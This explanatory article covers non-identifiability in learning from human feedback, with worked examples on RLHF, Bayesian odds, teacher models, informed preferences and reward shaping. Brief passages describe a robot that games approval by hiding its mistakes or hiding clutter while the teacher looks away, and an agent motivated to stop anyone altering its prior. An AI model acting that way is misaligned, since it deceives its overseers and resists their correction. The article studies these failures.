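# Non-identifiability in learning from human feedback

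## What a learner infers from feedback, and when data cannot settle it

Non-identifiability in learning from human feedback occurs when two or more hypotheses about what a person wants predict exactly the same feedback, so an AI system cannot determine which is true from any amount of feedback. The term comes from statistics, where a quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data would leave it undetermined. Non-identifiability causes harm when the hypotheses require different behaviour.

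The *teacher* is the human who gives feedback and whose wishes the system should serve, and the *learner* is the AI system that infers from this feedback what to do. *Feedback* is any signal the teacher gives, such as a choice between two answers, a rating, a button press, a demonstration, or a comment. The learner needs a *policy*, a rule that determines what it does in each situation. How good a policy is depends on a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the teacher's wishes. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves its policy by trial and error, this function is called *reward*, and it usually assigns numbers to single steps, which add up over time. Hardly any teacher could write such a function down, so the learner has to infer it.

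Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this for large language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model to imitate good answers. They then ask annotators to compare pairs of answers, and fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn a high reward, with a penalty for straying far from its starting point. In one of the paper's examples, two systems were asked who the South African president is. One answered Jacob Zuma, the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

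To turn such choices into numbers, the developers need an assumption about how choices depend on rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry formula. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that the annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each is chosen half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen 73 per cent of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is chosen 88 per cent of the time. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula from a model in which a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error and chooses the option with the larger total. This gives the formula when the errors are independent and follow the standard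 Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). Fitting the reward model means looking for the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

Adding 5 to the reward of every answer produces a tie between the old and new reward functions, because the formula uses only the difference between rewards and so gives the same probabilities. Zeng and colleagues note that in general no unique reward function maximises the likelihood, though fixing the reward of one reference option restores uniqueness. This tie is harmless, since the same answer still has the highest reward. The worrying ties involve the formula as well as the reward. RLHF estimates $r$ and assumes the formula, whereas a complete hypothesis about the teacher, here called a *teacher model*, covers both what the teacher wants and how the feedback depends on it.

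### Why equal predictions freeze the odds

Take two teacher models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and let $D$ be the whole record of feedback. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each model after the feedback:

$$p(M_1 \mid D)=\frac{p(D \mid M_1)\,p(M_1)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(M_2 \mid D)=\frac{p(D \mid M_2)\,p(M_2)}{p(D)}.$$

Divide the first by the second, and $p(D)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(M_1 \mid D)}{p(M_2 \mid D)}=\frac{p(M_1)}{p(M_2)}\times\frac{p(D \mid M_1)}{p(D \mid M_2)}.$$

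The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds times what *The Bayesian Way* (2025), an introduction to Bayesian statistics, calls by its standard name, the Bayes factor. Feedback affects the comparison of the two models only through this factor. If the models agree on the probability of every possible record, the factor is 1 for any $D$, and the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. Choosing questions cleverly does not help if the models also agree on the probability of every answer to every question the learner may ask, because each answer then multiplies the odds by 1.

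A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests an example. A man drinks coffee every morning, either because he wants it or because he cannot wake up without it, though he would prefer to drink less. Suppose he has a 95 per cent probability of drinking a cup on any given morning under both explanations, and a learner starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the first. After ten years of mornings the odds are still 3 to 1, because each observation is equally likely under both explanations.

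Two models may differ only slightly, with one giving a particular answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.7. If 0.8 is right, fifty questions with answers in the expected proportion multiply the odds in favour of the true model by about 3.6, and five hundred multiply them by nearly 390,000. A learner that can keep asking questions can therefore tell which model is right even when their predictions differ only slightly.

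Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, define the condition formally. Two parameter values are *observationally equivalent* if they give the data the same probability distribution, and a function of the parameter is *identified* if it takes the same value at any two equivalent parameter values. The data never change the relative probabilities of equivalent values, though they can raise or lower the probability of the group as a whole. For example, the two coffee models might have prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a third, in which the man drinks coffee only to be sociable at the office, might have the remaining 0.6. If he also drinks it alone on holiday, the third model is ruled out and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The learner has learned something about the man, but the odds between the two remaining models are still 3 to 1.

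The odds between $M_1$ and $M_2$ can drift when each is a family of hypotheses with adjustable parameters. Two families that can produce exactly the same range of predictions may still give a particular record different average probabilities, because the prior in one puts more weight on the parameter values that happen to fit. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* (2026) considers two causal structures that observation cannot tell apart, and finds that the posterior odds converge to a constant that depends only on the priors and need not be even. The drift is no better founded than the priors that produced it, though an onlooker could easily mistake it for evidence.

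A learner with a proper prior (one whose probabilities sum to 1) always has a well-defined posterior, even when several hypotheses fit the feedback equally well, so computing the posterior does not reveal the tie. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the general point that non-identifiability leaves some uncertainty even with infinite data, unless someone builds further restrictive assumptions into the prior. Such assumptions can make the learner certain, but that certainty does not come from anything the teacher did.

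### Too little data, a wrong model, and a tie

People often confuse non-identifiability with two other problems, because in all three the learner ends up without the right answer.

The simplest reason data may not settle what a learner should infer is that there is too little of it. Liu and colleagues report that a linear reward model on top of the language model LLaMA 7B uses 4,096 features, and a few hundred comparisons are not enough to determine that many weights. More comparisons solve this problem, except where no number of comparisons could determine the weights. To set aside the shortage of data, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability by whether a hypothetical dataset, infinite and exhaustive, would contain enough information to recover a reward function equivalent in behaviour to the true one. The definition also leaves out the learning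 algorithm, so if different reward functions fit such a dataset equally well, the engineering is not at fault.

A wrong model of the teacher causes a different problem, because the learner's hypotheses do not include the truth. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a grid world, a toy environment of squares. A human who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a reward at the bottom of the grid, because the reward at the top is beyond that horizon. The learner assumes that the human is noisily rational, meaning that the human sees all the options and picks better ones more often. Under that assumption, the walk makes sense only if the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, so the learner misjudges what the human wants. More walks of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong conclusion.

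How much an inaccurate model of the human distorts the inferred reward is partly an open question. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed human model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. It also finds a condition on the human's policy under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, and in its experiments the reward error fell consistently as the assumed model came closer to real behaviour. These last two results give reason to hope that studying people more closely could fix the problem.

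A better model of the teacher does not resolve a tie, in which the true model is already among the learner's hypotheses but a rival fits even unlimited data equally well. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore treats the ambiguity of the reward and the error in the behavioural model as separate problems. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour.) Adding hypotheses to guard against a wrong model can even create new ties, because each addition may fit the data as well as one already on the list. If the learner in the grid world considers short-sighted teachers as well as far-sighted ones, it no longer has to misread the walk, but the walk now fits both a short-sighted teacher who much prefers the top reward and a far-sighted teacher who values the two rewards about equally.

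Machine learning models are usually tested on how well they predict data held back from training. This test exposes a shortage of data and often exposes a wrong model. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans caution that accuracy on observed signals is less informative about whether a system has correctly inferred variables it cannot observe. A teacher's preferences are one such variable. The test also cannot distinguish between models that make the same predictions, because they earn the same score.

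### Ties that another question would break

The tie in the grid world is weak, because observing the human in a different grid can break it. If we move the top reward to within four steps of the human, the short-sighted teacher who prefers it will go and get it, so the two models no longer predict the same behavior.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) builds a theory on this observation. A learner watches an agent act optimally in an environment and keeps every reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Watching the agent in a second environment rules out any of these that would not make its behaviour optimal there too. If the learner can freely choose how actions lead from state to state, a small, logarithmic number of environments narrows the set as far as any experiment could. Amin and Singh call the ambiguity that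 this process removes *experimental* and the ambiguity that remains *representational*. Representational ambiguity is mainly the choice of unit and zero point. For example, an agent with rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states behaves in every environment exactly like one with rewards (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Experiments also cannot rule out a constant reward, since it makes all behaviour optimal, and Amin and Singh exclude it by definition.

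Teacher models can be equivalent on some questions or on all of them. If they agree only on the feedback collected so far, or on all questions of one kind, the learner's odds between them don't change while it keeps to those questions, but other questions may change them. No question can change the odds if the models agree on everything that anyone could ask the teacher.

Most of the ties a learner meets in practice are probably of the weaker grade, because it has seen so little data. In *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, points out that the theorems for recovering a utility function from choices require a great deal. Savage's theorem, a classic result of decision theory, has the agent rank all possible mappings from states of the world to outcomes. With ten states and ten outcomes, there are ten billion mappings, many of them nonsensical, and nobody will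 ever observe more than a small fraction of the choices between them.

In Amin and Singh's theory, the stronger grade of non-identifiability seems to involve little more than a change of units. But they assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment and that the learner knows this. Without that assumption, two hypotheses can fit the answers to every question and still differ in ways that matter. If the coffee drinker says he would want a cup even if he woke up fresh, that need not settle the matter, because he might also be mistaken about himself and say "yes" either way. The comment on Armstrong's post gives a more troubling case. People who try heroin go on to behave as if they wanted it, so a learner might conclude that people want heroin and that avoiding it is their mistake. With a suitable account of human error, this hypothesis predicts the same behaviour as the sensible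 one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* reports an argument by the philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin that two theories may predict the same observations at one time and different ones later, as new instruments and new background knowledge change what counts as observable. Similarly, the questions covered by "every question that anyone could put" can change, so a claim that two teacher models are equivalent needs to state the range of situations and questions it covers, and it does not carry over to a wider range.

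### Invisible angels

Physics has had such ties for centuries. Newton knew that his mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, and not knowing which is true never affected a calculation. Why should a tie between teacher models be worse?

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong answers with a joke theory that tiny invisible angels push every particle in the universe around, exactly as the equations of general relativity prescribe. The angel theory is as falsifiable as Einstein's, since any observation that refuted one would refute the other, so no observation will ever change their relative probability. The choice between them makes no practical difference, because an engineer predicting where a satellite will be tomorrow gets the same answer from both.

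Observing behaviour also never changes the relative probability of preferences that predict the same behaviour. A learner that only had to predict the man's next cup of coffee could use either model, but this learner has to act for him. It should brew coffee if he wants it, but if he wishes he could do without, it should help him cut down, and brewing another pot works against him. Armstrong adds that favouring simple theories, which is enough to dismiss the angels, does not identify the right account of human wishes.

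In Florens and Simoni's terms, what matters is whether the *best policy* is identified, and it can be even when the utility function is not. For example, adding 5 to every reward changes the utility function but not the best policy, whereas exchanging one coffee model for the other changes both.

Physics avoids this problem only if nobody's utility depends on the angels. Another comment on the post imagines an agent that cares about them. The agent might act differently if it believed in the angels, but only its prior could support that belief. It would therefore have an incentive to stop anyone from tampering with the prior, even though the tampering would not change any of its predictions. A learner with two coffee models is in much the same position. Its odds of 3 to 1 between them don't affect what it expects to see tomorrow morning, but they may well determine whether it puts the kettle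 on.

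## What the teacher wants and how feedback expresses it

To decide about the kettle, the learner has to guess both what the man wants and how his morning habit depends on it. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014) devised a general notation for these two guesses in *A social learning formalism for learners*. They meant it to fit any machine that tries to work out what a human wants it to do.

A typical learning algorithm interprets one kind of signal in one fixed way. An algorithm that learns from demonstrations, for instance, may treat each one as a perfect action plus some random error. Cederborg and Oudeyer instead group everything that could help a learner guess the teacher's wishes under the term *information sources*. These include demonstrations, presses of a "good" or "bad" button, spoken comments, glances at an object, facial expressions and even EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity.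 None of them has a meaning that the learner could look up, and the teacher may give some of them off unknowingly.

A press of a "good" button needs interpreting, as an EEG trace does, even though its meaning seems obvious. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, whose experiments Cederborg and Oudeyer cite, found that people sometimes reward a robot for a bad result to encourage it. When people had a separate button for encouragement, they used the reward button less for that purpose.

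*Artificial learners adopting normative conventions from human teachers* (Cederborg, 2017), a survey of the field, describes another experiment with buttons. When an agent moved to a bad location and then took a series of good steps back to its starting point, people tended to give more praise than blame over the whole loop. A learner that maximises praise minus blame would therefore keep repeating the loop, which was far from what these people intended. Demonstrations can mislead just as badly. A teacher who eats candy in front of the television does not necessarily want the robot to do the same, and a robot that treats the resulting tooth damage as the goal and finds a more efficient way to cause it has fundamentally misunderstood the teacher.

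Cederborg concludes that every algorithm that learns from human feedback depends on an interpretation of the teacher, whether or not its designer wrote it down. The Bradley-Terry formula is one such interpretation.

### Two guesses in one hypothesis

Cederborg and Oudeyer begin with a simplified world and remove the simplifications one at a time. At first the teacher has a utility function $u^*$, which gives a number to every combination of a world state $s$ and a robot action $\alpha$ and represents exactly what the teacher would want if fully informed. Another function, $\Omega$, turns wishes into feedback. It takes the situation, the history $h$ of earlier interactions and the utility function, and yields a probability for each signal $f$ that the teacher might give:

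$$f \sim \Omega(s,\alpha,h,u^*).$$

Cederborg and Oudeyer measure the learner's success by the expected value of $u^*(s,\pi(s))$ for its policy $\pi$ over the states it may meet. This measure does not include the feedback, so a robot can receive only praise and still fail. If a teacher stops pressing the button once the robot has mastered a task, a robot that maximizes presses does best to learn slowly and also gains by hiding its mistakes, but neither strategy makes it more successful by this measure.

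In the easiest version of the problem, the learner knows $\Omega$. For example, it may know that the teacher demonstrates the perfect action with probability 0.8 and otherwise acts at random. Or it may know that the number the teacher sends equals the utility of the latest action minus the average utility of the previous six actions. Then only $u^*$ is unknown, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate.

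The authors then take away the knowledge of $\Omega$. If the learner has $M$ candidates for the utility function and $N$ for $\Omega$, every combination describes a possible teacher, and there are $M \times N$ pairs to compare. After a signal $f$, the probability of a pair is

$$P(u_m,\Omega_n\mid f)=\frac{p(u_m)\,p(\Omega_n)\,p(f\mid s,\alpha,h,u_m,\Omega_n)}{\sum_{i,j}p(u_i)\,p(\Omega_j)\,p(f\mid s,\alpha,h,u_i,\Omega_j)}.$$

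To find the probability of a utility function by itself, the learner adds the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

Cederborg and Oudeyer call a candidate for $\Omega$ an *interpretation hypothesis*, because it is a hypothesis about how to interpret the feedback. They combine it with a hypothesis about what the teacher wants to form a hypothesis pair, which corresponds to a teacher model. Only whole pairs compete with each other, so the two hypotheses within a pair are not rivals.

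One of their examples shows why a learner should infer the teacher's wishes and the meaning of the feedback together. A robot throws a basketball, narrowly misses the hoop and is told "good robot". The teacher may want the ball as near the hoop as possible and praise any good throw, or may want only a ball through the hoop but praise throws that come closer than earlier ones. The praise favors both of these possibilities over, for example, a teacher who cares only about hits and praises only hits. If the learner kept separate probabilities for wishes and interpretations, it could not represent which wish goes with which interpretation of the praise.

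With many parameters, the sum over pairs becomes too large to compute. The paper sketches approximations that alternate between improving the guess at the utility function and improving the guess at the interpretation, holding the other fixed each time. This is sensible, but if two pairs fit the feedback equally well, the method may settle on either, depending on where it starts.

A real teacher has no explicit utility function, so the last version of the problem drops $u^*$. An interpretation hypothesis is now any learning algorithm, viewed as a hypothesis about how information sources relate to the teacher's *informed preferences*. These are roughly what she would want the learner to do if she knew and understood everything she considers relevant. For example, an algorithm that shifts the robot's policy towards highly rated actions embodies the hypothesis that high ratings go to good actions.

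Once a designer has specified such a hypothesis, the learner can test it. For example, a teacher with a rating button might compare the robot's latest action with the best possible one, the last two, or the last seven. If the robot keeps repeating an action, a teacher with a fixed standard should keep giving it the same rating, while a teacher who compares it with recent actions should soon rate it as neither better nor worse than usual.

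A robot can also use one source of information to help interpret another. Suppose 90 per cent of a teacher's evaluations are correct, and the other 10 per cent are wrong because she could not see an object that mattered. With enough data, the robot can learn the task despite the errors. It can then identify the wrong evaluations and search its camera images for what they had in common. After that, it can give less weight to her evaluations when something blocks her view. Cederborg and Oudeyer suggest the same approach for facial expressions, tone of voice and eye gaze.

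For the method to work, the learner must already understand at least one source reasonably well in some situations. The sources must also differ in what they depend on. If a teacher bases her comments, smiles and button presses on the same limited view of the room, the learner cannot discover what she failed to see by comparing them.

### From the rug to the cupboard

Cederborg and Oudeyer consider such a teacher when they drop the assumption that she sees everything. The utility function now depends on both the state of the world and the teacher's beliefs about it, since she may want the dust gone, want to believe that it is gone, or both. A robot that has swept the dust under the rug and received a "good" cannot tell whether she wants a clean apartment or merely a presentable one, perhaps because guests are coming. They advise the robot to wait until she is watching and then sweep the dust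 under the rug. A robot that maximises presses would instead wait until she looked away.

The rug therefore creates only a temporary tie. Near its end, the paper discusses cases where the best course of action is impossible to find even in principle. In these cases, several hypothesis pairs each have a non-negligible probability and call for different optimal policies, but all make identical predictions about everything the learner can observe. A footnote proposes that, if utility functions represent the informed preferences, the best the learner can do is collapse the tied pairs into a sum weighted by their prior probabilities.

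Cederborg and Oudeyer leave this case abstract, but a small household example shows how it works. A robot tidies up while its teacher is out. It can store the clutter where it belongs, which takes an hour, or hide it all in a cupboard, which takes five minutes, or leave it on the floor. When the teacher comes home she presses either "good" or "bad". The learner considers three teacher models:

- **Model A.** She wants only a clear floor, the sooner the better, and presses "good" when she sees one.
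- **Model B.** She wants her things stored. She never looks in the cupboard, and takes a clear floor as proof that everything is in its place.
- **Model C.** She wants her things stored, and she checks the cupboard every evening.

She is sometimes distracted and hits the wrong button, so no press is certain. The probability of "good" is as follows.

| What the robot did | Model A | Model B | Model C |
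|---|---|---|---|
| Stored the clutter | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hid it in the cupboard | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Left it on the floor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In models B and C the teacher wants the same thing, and only the way her feedback depends on it differs. Models A and B differ in both what she wants and how her feedback depends on it, but the differences cancel out, so both models predict the same feedback. The teacher in A wants only a clear floor and can see whether she has it, while the teacher in B wants more and wrongly believes she has it whenever the floor is clear.

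Suppose the learner starts with probabilities of 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. One day the robot hides the clutter and the teacher presses "good". Multiplying each prior by the probability of that press gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for A, 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for B and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for C. These add up to 0.58, and dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.621, 0.310 and 0.069. Six evenings might go like this:

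| Evening | Robot | Press | A | B | C | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 | stores | good | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | hides | good | 0.621 | 0.310 | 0.069 | 2 to 1 |
| 3 | leaves | bad | 0.621 | 0.310 | 0.069 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | hides | bad | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 2 to 1 |
| 5 | hides | good | 0.621 | 0.310 | 0.069 | 2 to 1 |
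| 6 | hides | good | 0.661 | 0.331 | 0.008 | 2 to 1 |

By the sixth evening, the feedback has all but ruled out C, the teacher who checks the cupboard. A "bad" press on the fourth evening raises C's probability for a day, because such a press is a slip under A and B but expected under C. But the probabilities of A and B rise and fall together, since the whole record has probability $0.9^5 \times 0.1 \approx 0.059$ under either of them. If the teacher keeps pressing "good" on nine evenings out of ten when the clutter is in the cupboard, the learner's probabilities approach two thirds for A and one third for B and stay there, even though the learner can by then predict her presses as well as anyone could.

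The learner still can't determine what to do with the clutter. If A is true, it should hide everything, because storing it would keep the floor covered for most of an hour. If B is true, it should store everything, because the teacher doesn't want a full cupboard. Her feedback would distinguish the two models if the cupboard were opened in front of her, but not while the door stayed shut, even if she pressed the buttons for years.

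A robot that only tries to collect "good" presses would hide the clutter, because storing and hiding both earn "good" nine times in ten and hiding saves time. That is the right policy if A is true, but the robot's choice would not be based on evidence for A.

A fourth teacher might look in the cupboard but care only that the floor is clear. A tie between her and Model A would be harmless, because the same policy is best for both.

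Cederborg and Oudeyer's proposal would merge Models A and B. Their prior probabilities add up to 0.6, of which A has two thirds and B one third, so the merged utility function is

$$\bar u(s,\alpha)=\tfrac{2}{3}\,u_A(s,\alpha)+\tfrac{1}{3}\,u_B(s,\alpha).$$

The merged hypothesis predicts the same presses as A and B did, so it can compete with C as a single hypothesis. Its probability starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.992 after the sixth evening. This is how, according to the paper, the collapse reduces the problem to the same type of inference problem as before. There is now one set of numbers to maximise, and a best policy exists again.

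But $\bar u$ does not describe any possible teacher. A teacher who wants only a clear floor does not care one third as much about storage, and one who wants her things stored is not two thirds satisfied by a full cupboard. The weights express the learner's uncertainty about the teacher and come entirely from the prior.

### What the teacher would want if she knew

Under Model B, the teacher approves of the robot's work every evening without knowing about the full cupboard, and she would be annoyed if she found it. To count the robot's work as a failure, we need a standard other than her approval, which informed preferences provide.

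The exact definition of informed preferences starts from a particular choice that the learner faces. The set $\Sigma$ contains all the knowledge that the teacher lacks and would consider relevant to that choice if she became aware of it. It can include plain facts, such as what is in a box, as well as concepts she has never understood, strategies she has not thought of, and corrections of misunderstandings that made her want something. The *informed version* of the teacher is the person she would be if she acquired everything in $\Sigma$. The teacher's informed preferences are that person's opinion about which of the learner's available actions would be best for the actual, uninformed teacher.

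Cederborg and Oudeyer explain the last clause with a story. Steve expects a man called Bill to break into his building and, as revenge, has bought a robot to film him doing it. One night a masked burglar arrives who is plainly much taller than Bill. The robot hides and sends video, and Steve, who wants a picture of Bill's face, orders it forward. If Steve knew that the burglar was a stranger who would steal the expensive robot on sight, he would presumably want it to stay hidden. In that case, the robot should stay hidden despite his orders.

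Now suppose the robot does not routinely keep its video, so Steve will never find out who the burglar was unless the robot moves. Learning that it wasn't Bill may matter more to him than the robot does. An informed Steve would already know this, so if he chose for himself, he would save the robot. We should therefore ask what an informed Steve would choose for the Steve who doesn't know, which is slightly different from asking what Steve would want if he were informed.

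In the cupboard example, the definition includes the cupboard's contents in $\Sigma$ under model B, because the teacher would change her mind if she saw them. It excludes them under model A, because seeing them would make no difference to her. The idea of an informed preference clarifies what the learner is uncertain about, but the odds remain 2 to 1.

Philosophers have argued about a similar idea for decades. Rosati (1995) uses the name "Ideal Advisor" for several theories of a person's good, including those of John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), Railton holds that something is good for me if and only if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Writers on AI still use the notion. IEAI (2026), a research brief from a Munich institute for AI ethics, distinguishes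 the preferences people reveal by their choices from the "ideal" ones they would have if they were rational and informed. Cederborg and Oudeyer ask for knowledge and understanding but do not require rationality separately.

By definition, the informed teacher needs to know only what she herself would consider relevant. This is far less than everything, but it can still be more than anyone could find out. In one of Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples, a robot would crush a butterfly by rolling forward. If the butterfly lives, it will distract Steve while he is driving the next day and cause a fatal crash. The robot should therefore roll forward, though it has no hope of knowing this. Cederborg and Oudeyer reply that any robot with a sensible goal is in the same position and can only make the best guess available. This seems right for unknown facts, because a standard of success can be clear even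 when nobody can tell whether a robot has met it.

However, the definition considers the relevance of one fact at a time and does not specify what else the teacher knows when she judges it. Suppose the cupboard is damp and the clutter includes the only copies of some old letters. A teacher who learned only about the damp might not care, and neither might one who learned only about the letters, but anyone who knew both would want the letters moved. Expanding the definition to include facts that matter only in combination would fix this, but the set of relevant facts would be much larger and the learner would have far more to guess.

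The definition also does not specify how the teacher acquires the knowledge. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention the long-term effects of overcrowded prisons as one of the things that might change Steve's mind. He could learn about these from a table of figures or by spending a week in a crowded cell, and his opinion about sending Bill there might depend on which he did. If so, there are at least two informed versions of Steve, and the definition does not specify which one counts. Loeb (1995) considers the manner of presentation in a critique of Brandt's theory. He holds that all such theories fail because of their causal approach, and that philosophers should abandon them. The worry about causes is serious, since information can produce a desire without giving a reason for it, as a vivid photograph often does.

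Shemmer finds a different limit in Railton's account. What someone's informed self could reasonably want them to want depends on what it could reliably convey to them. This affects the robot less, because Cederborg and Oudeyer's informed teacher ranks the robot's actions rather than her own desires, so the robot can store the clutter without first persuading anyone to want it stored.

The information may also change what the teacher wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer accept this and count the changed preferences. In their example, if Steve came to understand why his brain craves revenge, he might conclude that he should not seek it, and then a robot that helps him get it is not doing what he would prefer on reflection. It is unclear why this reformed Steve's preferences should override those of the Steve who bought the robot.

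Murphy (1999) reports two versions of this challenge. Connie Rosati doubts that a hypothetical self's desires have authority over the actual person. David Sobel argues that the limitations such theories idealise away are fundamental to how we value things. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, he concludes that the whole approach is unworkable.

Sobel's objection is probably the strongest one to the robot's version of the idea too. Cederborg and Oudeyer's last clause requires the informed Steve to consider the other Steve's needs, such as his need to find out who the burglar was, but the informed Steve still decides what counts as best. If learning everything relevant has changed how he values revenge, safety or his own property, his judgment will reflect the changed values despite the clause.

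It is also unclear what "best for the teacher" covers. Rosati notes that a fully informed person might want herself to want things that are not part of her own good. For example, if Steve decides to spare Bill because of what prison overcrowding does to society, that may be admirable, but it is hard to see how it is best for Steve. If the informed version of Steve may consider other people, the standard is what Steve would want overall. Otherwise, the prisons should not have been on the list.

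*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates informed preferences from ideal ones and argues that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics maintain. For a robot, the size of the choice probably matters most. When the robot is deciding where to put the clutter, the woman's informed preference depends on knowing what is in the cupboard and perhaps about the damp, and she would still be recognisably the same woman if she knew these things. The more of her life a choice involves, the less the informed woman would resemble her. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question the starting assumption that preferences adequately represent human values.

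Even a learner that accepts the definition has limited evidence, because the feedback always comes from the teacher as she is now. Vallinder, in *Preferences*, a dissertation on full-information theories and machine superintelligence, asks separately how to determine a person's current preferences and how to extrapolate them to what she would want with full information. An interpretation hypothesis in Cederborg and Oudeyer's final sense covers both steps at once, since it leads directly from feedback to informed preferences. Suppose two hypotheses agree completely about the present Steve, but on one of them a course in cognitive science would cure him of his wish for revenge, and on the other it would not. Both predict the same orders and button presses as long as he does not take the course. Cederborg and Oudeyer concede that most hypotheses of this kind are useless in practice, because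 nobody can test them.

The robot could try to test this possibility by teaching Steve. If he changed his mind, the robot would have learned something about what he used to want, but the teaching would also have changed what he wants now. Cederborg's survey treats a milder form of this problem as an open question. It discusses a system that probes a human driver to estimate his driving style and assumes that style won't change. A driver who finds the probing annoying may start to drive differently.

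## Reward ambiguity when the interpretation of feedback is known

Even in the easiest version of Cederborg and Oudeyer's problem, where only the teacher's wishes are unknown, many reward functions usually fit the feedback, no matter how much of it the learner receives. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions remain possible for each common kind of feedback, and when the learner's choice among them matters.

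The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. In each state $s$, the learner takes an action $a$, moves to a next state $s'$, and receives a reward $R(s,a,s')$. The environment's *dynamics* give the probability of each next state. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected total discounted reward.

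### Different rewards, same decisions

Suppose a robot stands in the street with a parcel. It can leave the parcel at the gate, which ends the job, or go up to the porch. On the porch it can hand the parcel over, which also ends the job, or it can wait. There are three states (street, porch and done), and the discount factor is 0.9. Two reward functions for this job are:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
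|---|---|---|
| Leave the parcel at the gate | 4 | 4 |
| Go up to the porch | 0 | 9 |
| Wait on the porch | 0 | −1 |
| Hand the parcel over | 6 | −4 |

The totals in the two columns agree, even though handing the parcel over is the best step in one and the worst in the other. Leaving the parcel at the gate earns 4 in both. Going to the porch and handing it over earns 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 under the true reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−4) = 5.4 under the shaped one. If the robot waits on the porch for one step before handing it over, it earns 4.86 in both. If it waits there forever, it earns 0 in both, because under the shaped reward the discounted penalties of 1 per step add up to the 9 it gained on arrival.

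The shaped column comes from the true one by *potential shaping*. This gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, with 0 for any state that ends the job, and sets

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the porch has a potential of 10 and the other states have 0. The robot gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it enters the porch, loses 10 when it leaves, and loses 10 − 9 = 1 for each step it waits there. Over a whole trajectory, all the shaping terms cancel except the potential of the starting state, so all policies lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

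Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether such an ambiguity does harm. Let $f(R)$ be all the data that a source would yield if the true reward were $R$, and let $g(R)$ be the result that someone wants from the reward, such as the set of optimal policies. Unlimited data can narrow the candidates only to those with the same $f$. The ambiguity is harmless for the purpose $g$ if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)\quad\text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

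The condition requires every reward consistent with the data to give the same result. Whether it holds depends on what the reward is used for. Either column can be used to steer the robot, but a delivery firm that wanted to know how much its customers value a personal handover would get 6 from one column and −4 from the other.

### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Shaping is one of several changes to a reward function that can leave the data unchanged. *Positive scaling* multiplies all rewards by the same positive number. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping the average reward the same. Suppose the resident opens the door half the time and a neighbour the other half. Rewards of 10 for the resident and 2 for the neighbour average 6, and so do the same rewards swapped. A *mask* lets the rewards of certain steps, typically ones that never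 happen, take any value.

The broadest change is the *optimality-preserving transformation*, which alters the reward in any way that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, $R_2$ is such a transformation of $R_1$ if some function $\Psi$ on the states satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[R_2(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Psi(s')\right]\le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under $R_1$. The function $\Psi$ is then the best total that the learner can expect from each state under the new reward.

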